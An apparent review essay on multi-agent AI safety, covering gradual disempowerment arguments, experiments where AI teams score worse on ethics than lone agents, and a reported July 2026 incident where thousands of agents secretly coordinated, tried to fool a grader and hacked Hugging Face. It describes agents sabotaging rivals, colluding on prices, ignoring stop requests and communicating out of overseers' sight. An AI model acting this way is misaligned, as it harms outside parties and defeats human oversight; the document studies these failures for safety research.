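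### When institutions stop depending on people

A later paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), relies less on hidden objectives. It begins with why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People have some explicit control over these systems, for example through voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because the systems need human work and thought. For instance, a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if it doesn't care about them.

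If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people's implicit influence weakens. Companies need fewer employees, and states depend less on their citizens for revenue and administration. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, as when people who don't matter economically find it harder to defend their political rights. All this can happen while every AI does what its user asks, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts an intermediate stage in which people lose their positions to human-AI teams before they have to compete with AI agents working alone. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents the bleakest version, in which this process is the default even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users, and humanity is unlikely to survive it for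 long.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and aligned AIs can invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages. People with money would still influence culture through what they consume.

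Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power against their will. They could ask truthful AIs what was about to happen. They are few enough to negotiate, and they would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as in the two-firm race. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

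Defenders of the argument reply that this depends on what "solved alignment" means. They argue that the harm could occur without any misalignment if the term means that AIs do what their developers want and approve of, though the problem disappears by definition if it means that AIs carry out the considered wishes of all humanity. They also doubt that AI advice would be enough, because an AI might correctly tell people that their government needs drastic reform and then refuse to help with anything that could destabilise it.

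Davidson's objection is persuasive about the few people at the top, but he accepts that markets and politics could disempower most people without any elite plotting to seize power. For someone with no capital and no useful work, it may matter little that a few owners are still in control. Davidson also describes a version that he finds more plausible than he expected, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete, customers come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, and people who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. It requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. He suspects this state wouldn't last, because people would set millions of AIs to work on improving alignment.

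He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since an aligned AI might make better ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It discusses the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between incapacitation, where people lose the power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Davidson's aligned advisers could prevent incapacitation, but people who value governing themselves would still object to disenfranchisement.

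Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues on sociological grounds for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. People have organised against technologies that threatened them, and their expectations alone can change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects conflict, reversals and sudden changes instead of a smooth decline. This is a good reason to distrust any single forecast, but resistance may fail, and its timing probably matters. A strike can stop a company that needs its workers, but it has little force once the company has replaced them.

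### Whether alignment has to start again at each level

Großmann argues more generally that alignment has to be re-established at each level of organisation. If developers use a model's alignment to justify releasing it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. The original guarantee doesn't extend to groups if researchers need a separate concept of group alignment. The same problem arises when an aligned group of AIs deals with people, institutions and changing incentives.

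He supports this with experiments on groups of agents, but concedes that none of them shows the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The bad results could therefore come from flaws the individual agents already had. The two-firm race avoids this problem because it assumes perfect obedience. It proves that agents who are each aligned with their owner don't always form an aligned group, but it can't show how often real groups fail.

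If alignment doesn't compose, aligning individual agents isn't enough. To show that it is useless, Großmann would need evidence that groups of aligned agents do no better than groups of misaligned ones, and he offers none. The race suggests that aligned groups do better. A fine works on an obedient AI because its owner has to pay. An AI that didn't care about its owner's money could ignore the fine, and an AI that deceived the regulator might never receive one. This is compatible with Großmann's recommendation that alignment complement political and institutional measures.

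### Better agents or different rules

One way to sort these cases is to imagine that the rules stay the same while every agent becomes as capable and as faithful to its owner as possible. Any harm that remains must come from the rules or from what the owners want.

Some harms would largely disappear. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing, in which software sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, and the software responds by sending still more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. A system that accounted for how its data was collected could avoid the loop. Much of the production web would disappear too, because faithful AIs would keep shareholders informed and wouldn't acquire opaque goals of their own.

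For other harms, better agents would help only partly. Critch describes two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if their detection systems report an attack. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Placing people between the system and the weapons doesn't prevent this if those people receive a false report and have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make the war less likely, but an error would still be catastrophic as long as both countries kept the policy of immediate retaliation.

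Better agents can even make a problem worse. Public offices that accept comments and applications have relied on the effort of writing them to keep the numbers down. If AIs faithfully write one for everybody who asks, they can overwhelm the office even if no single AI does anything wrong. The office would have to change how it accepts or processes submissions. Similarly, if AIs serve the owners of capital well and most people own none, more faithful service won't give those who don't an income or a vote that counts. That would take changes to taxes, ownership or political rights.

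Changing the rules requires someone with authority over all the players. A national regulator can fine both firms in the race. But in Critch's third version of the production web, countries compete for business by loosening their regulations, so governments are in the same position as the two firms, and no higher authority can fine them. They would have to rely on repeated dealings and on detecting violations quickly, and for that they would need monitoring systems that all of them could trust.

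## Whether groups of aligned agents stay aligned

The two obedient AIs in the race served rival owners, but most groups of agents in use today are teams that work for one operator. One might expect a team to behave at least as well as a single agent, because its members have no conflicting interests and could catch each other's mistakes.

Alignment composes under a given standard of behaviour, such as a written specification, if every group whose members individually meet the standard also meets it as a group. Experiments can show how often groups fall short, by how much, and why.

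A fair test compares a single agent with a group using the same model, task, information, tools and grading. The single agent has to do well, because otherwise there is no alignment for the group setting to undermine. The test also has to measure how useful the result is, because a system that does nothing will rarely break a rule.

### A consultancy and a software team

Shen and colleagues ran this comparison on 12 tasks, mainly with Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of them, a client asks a consultancy for a plan to raise profits or cut costs. Each request draws on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or candidate. For example, one comes from a bank whose most profitable borrowers are poorer households and minorities who keep refinancing their loans. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.)

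The consultancy's agents have roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They email one another in rounds, and a communications director writes the final proposal. The lone agent also received a list of the roles and instructions to simulate the consultants' discussion before writing.

AI models from several providers graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on two rubrics, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. Proposals score higher on the business rubric if they are specific, original and likely to make or save the client a lot of money quickly. The ethics rubric has eight parts adapted from Claude's constitution, on topics such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy.

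In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coding agents, who approve each other's work. One program has to recommend 50 news articles, attracting as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation, but the researchers gave the false articles more views on average. The other has to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. In each task, no program can meet both targets. The researchers graded the programs by running them on new data, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge.

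On average, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than lone agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. The ethics gap was 0.15 for sepsis and 0.14 for news, and the teams again scored higher on business. Shen and colleagues report that the lone agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics for the bank's request, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In the examples they print, the lone agent refuses to target vulnerable borrowers and proposes financial education instead. The team proposes to find customers in low-income postcodes, sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and prepare documents to defend the practice to regulators.

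Refusals accounted for just over a fifth of the lone agents' advantage in ethics scores. Lone agents refused more often, and a refusal gets close to full marks for ethics. On the original 7-point scale, their advantage was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. When both lone agents and teams wrote a plan for growing a social media app, the lone agents averaged 6.53 and the teams 3.41.

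The AI graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. The raters didn't know whether a lone agent or a team had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the lone agents' proposals 0.72 on average and the teams' 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and each person saw only two or three of the scenarios, so we don't know how closely raters would have agreed. But the gap was large, and it barely changed when the researchers removed the refusals.

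In the software tasks, "less aligned" has a weaker meaning, which is that a team balanced two targets differently from the same model working alone. No program could meet both targets, so a team that missed more sepsis cases to save money hadn't disobeyed its instructions. Most people would think the lone agent's balance is better when lives are at stake, but the comparison uses that balance as its standard.

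### What went wrong inside the teams

The transcripts point to two problems. First, dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about, whereas a lone agent had to consider the whole request. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches usually just did their part. In the news task, 30 of 50 lone agents combined a language model's judgements with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

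In one team, an agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise misinformation, while a second agent wrote ranking code that put likely misinformation first. The team's result was 88% misinformation, compared with 20% for the lone agent in the matching run. The second agent called its ranking a "priority score", which would make sense in a tool that helps human moderators find false articles. Perhaps it misunderstood what the list was for, in which case no agent in the team decided to trade accuracy for views.

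Second, objections had little effect. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Agents that refused to take part also dropped out of the correspondence. The communications director therefore heard mostly from agents willing to help, and was less likely to refuse. This resembles selection on a very small scale, since the mix of agents in the discussion changed even if no agent changed its mind. Other agents responded to an unethical idea by adding caveats to it.

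Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one news run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

In a sample of 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents each, team size and reporting lines had only small effects on ethics, but the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a clear effect.

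### Whether better models close the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. A smaller gap could mean that the new model is more careful everywhere or that it copes better with working in a team. To separate these, they fitted

score = baseline + β₁G + β₂N + β₃GN

where G is 1 for a team and 0 for a lone agent, and N is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The effect of being in a team is β₁ for the old model and β₁ + β₃ for the new one. The number β₂ measures how much the upgrade changed lone agents, and the interaction term, β₃, measures how much more it changed teams. If the new model were safer by the same amount everywhere, β₃ would be zero. If it removed the gap between teams and lone agents, β₃ would cancel β₁.

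| Ethics score | Team effect, Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Upgrade, lone agent (β₂) | Extra upgrade for teams (β₃) | Team effect, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap between lone agents and teams nearly disappeared. This is the best evidence in the study that training an individual model can carry over to a group. In the news task, lone agents and teams improved equally, so the gap did not change.

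The interaction term, β₃, is hard to interpret because scores can't exceed 1. On sepsis, lone agents with Opus 4.5 scored close to 1, and judging by β₂, those with Opus 4.1 scored only slightly lower. Lone agents therefore had almost no room to improve, while teams had plenty, so a model that had become more cautious everywhere would also produce a positive β₃. In the news task, where lone agents did have room to improve, β₃ was zero. The upgrade made the teams safer, but the experiment can't establish that it did so by improving how the agents work together.

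Results also varied by developer. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, while the two GPT models showed no consistent gap. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, so their teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly. Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against principles from OpenAI's published specification, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

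The main follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), shares several authors with the first study. It tested five Claude models on the two software tasks, with a team of one manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the program must catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must catch at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so even a perfect program would exceed the limit.

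The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than lone agents, first on the share of sepsis cases caught and then on the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

The sepsis gap almost vanished with Opus 4.5 but was large in its successors, although the two studies organised their teams differently. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't infer how a team will behave from tests of the lone agent, or from the same team's results on another task. The follow-up also repeated the consultancy tasks and found a clear gap for Opus 4.1, some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the rest. Both studies come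 largely from Anthropic and its research programmes, and the follow-up used only Claude models. The finding would be more secure if independent researchers reproduced it with other models.

### When groups do better

A second agent can also act as a second safeguard. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests, giving each request first to a lone agent and then to a pair in which one copy of the model received the request and could delegate work to another. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lone agent fully carried out 10 of the requests, and the second copy in the pair fully carried out only 2 of the instructions that reached it. For Kimi K2.5, the counts were 12 and 10.

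Claude's improvement is about what one would expect if both copies had to agree and each decided independently. The lone agent complied about 20% of the time, so two independent copies would both comply about 4% of the time, or on 2 requests in 49. The match may be a coincidence, since copies of one model probably tend to refuse the same requests.

The other four models got worse. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 15 requests to 38, Qwen3-Max from 7 to 31, GPT-5 from 11 to 18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 12 to 14. But this wasn't quite a fair test of delegation. The first copy in each pair was normally under pressure to finish the task, such as a deadline, and the lone agent wasn't. The second copy's score also counts how often it completed the instruction it received, and GPT-5 and Gemini nearly always removed the harmful intent before passing an instruction on. Ying and colleagues think these two models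 often removed too little, but some of the completed work may have been harmless. The result for DeepSeek is more convincing, because its first copy passed on the harmful intent in 32 of 49 cases.

Groups can also be more effective than agents working separately. Anthropic had 45 agents share a forum while they searched open-source software for security flaws. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas where the separate agents had been told to look, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. The task suited a group because one agent's failure to find a flaw didn't harm the other agents' work.

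### Failures of competence

One way to diagnose a group's failure is to ask what would fix it. If the agents lacked competence, a more capable model should fix it. If the group was badly designed, new roles or rules should fix it, even with the same model. If the agents were misaligned, the failure remains until they become less willing to do harm.

Hidden-profile tasks, which social psychologists devised for human groups, test a group's competence at sharing information. The facts that every member knows favour the wrong option, but each member also has private facts, and all the facts together favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares groups of LLM agents on these tasks with a single agent that has all the facts. If the single agent succeeds and the group fails, the model can do the reasoning, so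 the group's failure must come from the interaction.

Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, in which four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. A lone agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models were right in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. The shared facts favored the wrong option, and discussion didn't overcome this. Human groups have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in which groups discussed shared information much more than private information and were less likely to find the right answer when facts were hidden.

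None of the agents in these groups was trying to reach the wrong answer. The large improvement with Mythos 5 suggests that capability helps, but making agents more trusting of one another isn't enough. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that believed every unusual report from a colleague would do better in the first experiment but worse in this one.

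Coding agents have similar trouble. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, asked two agents to each add one of two compatible features to the same software. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing. Messaging reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise the success rate. Newer models coordinate differently. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because they avoided working on the same files. Sonnet 5 agents shared more files and still got most changes accepted, but every group's game was bad.

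### Failures of group design

The sepsis results look more like a design problem. Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than lone agents. Some agents noticed the failure but treated it as somebody else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present.

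Across the five models, lone agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing shrank the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. In the news task they account for only 16%, and even that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't control these behaviours directly, so something else about the teams may have led both to less testing and to worse programs.

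The attempts to repair the teams are stronger evidence because they changed the teams' design but kept the same model. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of lone agents. With Mythos Preview, they went from 59 points below an ordinary lone agent to about 25 above it. A fairer comparison is with a lone agent that was also reminded about safety, and the teams did about as well as that agent. On the news task, the remedy closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

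The same individually trained agents can therefore behave well or badly depending on who is responsible for what. But the remedy depends on individual alignment too, because a safety lead that didn't care about patients would have no reason to use its authority.

Some rules would produce bad outcomes even among well-meaning agents. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) addresses this by keeping the models fixed and changing only the rules of a game in which agents can eliminate one another. Under each set of rules, it takes the language models' rate of unsafe outcomes and subtracts the rate for a cooperative reference group that occasionally makes mistakes. If even the cooperative group often fails, the obvious first step is to redesign the rules. If the difference is large, the rules allow a better outcome that the language models aren't choosing.

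### Failures of alignment

The bank's loan proposal is hard to explain by incompetence or an unclear division of labour. The team's plan was more detailed than the lone agent's, and although some agents had recognised the ethical problem, the team responded by adding paperwork that would help the bank defend itself. A safety lead might have stopped the proposal, but the other agents were still willing to write it. The consultancy gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, which suggests that training individual models can make them less willing to write such proposals.

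Discussion may also change what agents find acceptable, even when they don't divide the work. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) finds that models judging moral dilemmas in small groups are more willing to accept harm to one person for the greater good than models judging alone. Philosophers disagree about such dilemmas, so whether this shift counts as misalignment depends on the specification. A developer who checks a model's moral judgements one conversation at a time may therefore get different answers from the ones that teams of the model will act on.

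The clearest misbehaviour came from an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents incompatible tasks. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and disguised what they were doing.

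Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, in which agents had conflicting instructions. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often after the agents had worked out that their instructions conflicted. Some apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before the truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them.

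The operators designed this group badly by giving three agents conflicting orders and control over the same machine. Still, a well-behaved agent should ask what is going on before it sabotages an agent it doesn't know. This isn't strictly a case of aligned agents forming a misaligned group, because each agent broke an ordinary standard of conduct. Each had probably seemed aligned before because nobody had tested it with a rival present. Developers could include rivals, even scripted ones, when they train and test a single agent.

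Anthropic's pricing game contains both a failure of this kind and a purer failure of composition. In the first round with a private channel, one seller told the others that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. Anthropic doesn't break these results down by model, but a developer could test any model for such offers and train it not to make or accept them. It is harder to rule out matching public prices, which the sellers did without the private channel. Matching a rival's price is normal business, and a ban would also stop a shop from matching a discount. Each seller can therefore follow a standard that is reasonable for a single shop while the group keeps prices high.

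## Whether many copies of a model are one agent or a population

In most of the experiments in the last section, the members of a group were copies of one model. This could make alignment much easier. If a thousand copies act as one agent, a developer who aligns the model has aligned all of them. But each copy reads different instructions and messages. If these make the copies behave differently enough, or if the copies influence one another, tests of the model on its own won't show how the group will behave.

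### What counts as one

*The Pando Problem* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) questions the assumption that an AI is an obvious individual, which researchers make when they ask whether it is scheming or protecting its goals. A person is an obvious individual because one body, one memory and one set of genes stay together for life, but the equivalents in AI systems do not stay together in this way. Kulveit uses the example of Pando, an aspen grove in Utah that can be counted as one tree or as a forest, because its tens of thousands of genetically identical trunks grow from a single root system.

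Ant colonies raise the same difficulty. An economist can describe a colony as a market, where a strong scent trail works like a high price and draws workers towards rich food, while a biologist can describe it as a single organism with ants for cells. Both descriptions help predict where the ants will go, so nobody has to choose between them. With AI, however, the choice affects what developers test and what they change when something goes wrong.

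The table compares five candidates for the unit. A persona is a character that a model plays, such as Claude.

| Unit | What goal it has | What passes to new copies | How people can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General tendencies, but no fixed task | The whole file, exactly | Retrain or withdraw the model |
| Instance | The task in its instructions | Usually nothing, sometimes its notes | Stop it or change its instructions |
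| Persona | The character's values | The prompt and training that produce the character | Change the prompt or the training |
| Coordinated group | A joint goal, if the members adopt one | Messages, files and conventions | Cut its channels, delete its records or change its rules |
| Lineage | Possibly none | Designs, weights and training data | Change what goes into the next model |

No row is the best answer to all three questions. Developers copy and retrain weights, but the same weights don't guarantee the same goal. The three Claude copies that had to rewrite the same software in different languages sabotaged one another. An instance has a clearer goal, but stopping one leaves the others running. One model can play many personas, and one persona can carry over to several models. A group may pursue something that none of its members would pursue alone, and it may form again after somebody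 breaks it up. Lineages matter mostly over longer periods, when selection can act on them.

A thousand copies of a model can count as one agent for retraining and as a population for predicting what they will do.

### Copies that act alike

When 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, it was part of a wider pattern. In a fiction workshop run by Anthropic, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents were able to talk to each other, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

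This habit can be disastrous when agents share something scarce. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The copies behaved alike but did not act as one agent, since a single agent in charge of all the queues would have had no reason to compete with itself.

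Anthropic saw the same thing in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game behind the race between two firms. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. A player who knows that its copies will do whatever it does should cooperate, because they all do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect. These agents were similar enough for that reasoning to work, but they didn't act on it.

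Identical copies are easier to fix, because a developer only has to retrain the model once, while a company with a thousand careless employees has to retrain each of them. But the copies also share any fault the developer hasn't found, so one copy is a poor check on another.

How poor depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose a company asks n copies to rate a risk and averages the ratings, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The average is then only as reliable as the average of

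n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reviewers. If ρ is 0, a thousand copies count as a thousand reviewers. If ρ is 0.2, they count as about five, and no number of extra copies can raise that above five.

Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, chance alone would give 33%. Errors were most strongly correlated among the largest and most accurate models.

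### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of copies acting together happened in July 2026. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining it. They published their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own account the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

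OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain hidden text, called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw couldn't be used in the way the task required.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks realised it could leave messages for other agents in a software service they all used, and it posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

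The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the grader to also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so they could have passed by handing the flags in. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the grader. Some of this work led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the grader worked.

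Early on 11 July one agent found a way into the company's systems, and another reproduced it and posted it for the rest. The share of agents on the message board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 took part in total. A large fraction of the agents stopped running early the next day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

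The agents were well organised in some ways. The one that had started the board gave its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments for the rest.

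But the agents didn't work like parts of a single mind. They overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to stop, and in a few cases traded favours. One agent promised to sacrifice its run and then tried to delay, and another pressed it to keep its word. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which a single agent would have no need to do.

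### The case for a shared disposition

On one reading, OpenAI trained a misaligned model and then ran it many times. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

The training records support this reading. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. It found that agents without the tool had occasionally improvised their own channels during training, and that training had rewarded this. In one of the runs that led to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Cheating on tasks also increased.

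On 6 July, OpenAI accidentally erased an earlier message board that agents had been using since May. It was rebuilding the software service, and its incident leaders didn't understand what the board was. Two days later, new agents created another board by a different method. They couldn't have read the old messages, so the idea must have come from their training or their situation. At least two agents had the idea independently, because the founder of the main board didn't know that another agent had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

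However, the research model's weights can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the same weights behaved differently depending on the task and how much reasoning they were allowed. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did were usually stuck. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join.

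A few agents refused at least part of the activity. One looked at the board, wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical", and did not take part. Another kept attacking but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines.

Other models have done similar things. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. This shows that the tendency isn't limited to one set of weights, although different companies may train similar tendencies into their models.

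The test conditions also matter. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its monitors for the agents' written reasoning weren't running. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that, on a new test, the tendency to break into outside infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model has the instructions and software that customers' versions use, with no change to its weights. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't say which models it tested, and it had locked the research model away after the incident.

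### The case for spread

On the other reading, the misbehaviour passed from agent to agent. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. The other three are cheating, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason for their own. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had paused treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

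Agents could also restrain one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents to consent. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. Both were probably willing to take part in the hacking.

Copying is hard to distinguish from independent invention, even with full transcripts. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently on its own, had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long, and its mailbox did come into use. Later still, an agent inspected a third mailbox and wrote that it would adopt "this new convention". Wijk and colleagues call this the earliest clear case they found of an agent copying the idea. When other agents began to post on the board,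 its founder wrongly concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time, although they had found the founder's own messages.

The main problem with this reading is that the agents that saw the board weren't a random sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have given such agents an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway.

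The agents' stated reasons also support this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment was fastest. Ninety-seven wanted to learn about the grader or get access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. (An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.) These figures suggest that most agents joined to pursue an aim they already had, after learning of a new way to do so from the board. But the board also helped spread the false belief about the grader, and the attack would have had little point without that belief.

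Much of this evidence depends on AI analysts. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from a different family, but the investigation shows that this can be hard to arrange.

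The two readings are compatible, and I'd be surprised if either were enough alone.

A model that has learned to look for peers and cooperate with them would be easy for its own copies to persuade. Agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The sudden rise in participation on 11 July is hard to explain without the messages, but it shows only that news of an opportunity spread, and the agents' goals may not have changed.

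### Studies of how behaviour spreads

*Mind Viruses* (2026) tests this kind of spread by putting a self-spreading idea or goal in one agent's instructions. That agent passes the idea to other agents in messages, and they write it into files. An agent that loses its memory can pick the idea up again by reading those files. In this way an idea can take over a group and change the group's goal. The idea failed to spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about self-spreading ideas.

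Anderson takes a similar lesson from Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), which he cites as showing that the spread of misaligned ideas is currently easy to prevent. He cautions that researchers may find it hard to invent ideas as contagious as those that would arise in a real group. The July agents were offering each other help with a problem they all had, rather than passing on an arbitrary slogan, and a warning about strange ideas might not have made them refuse that help.

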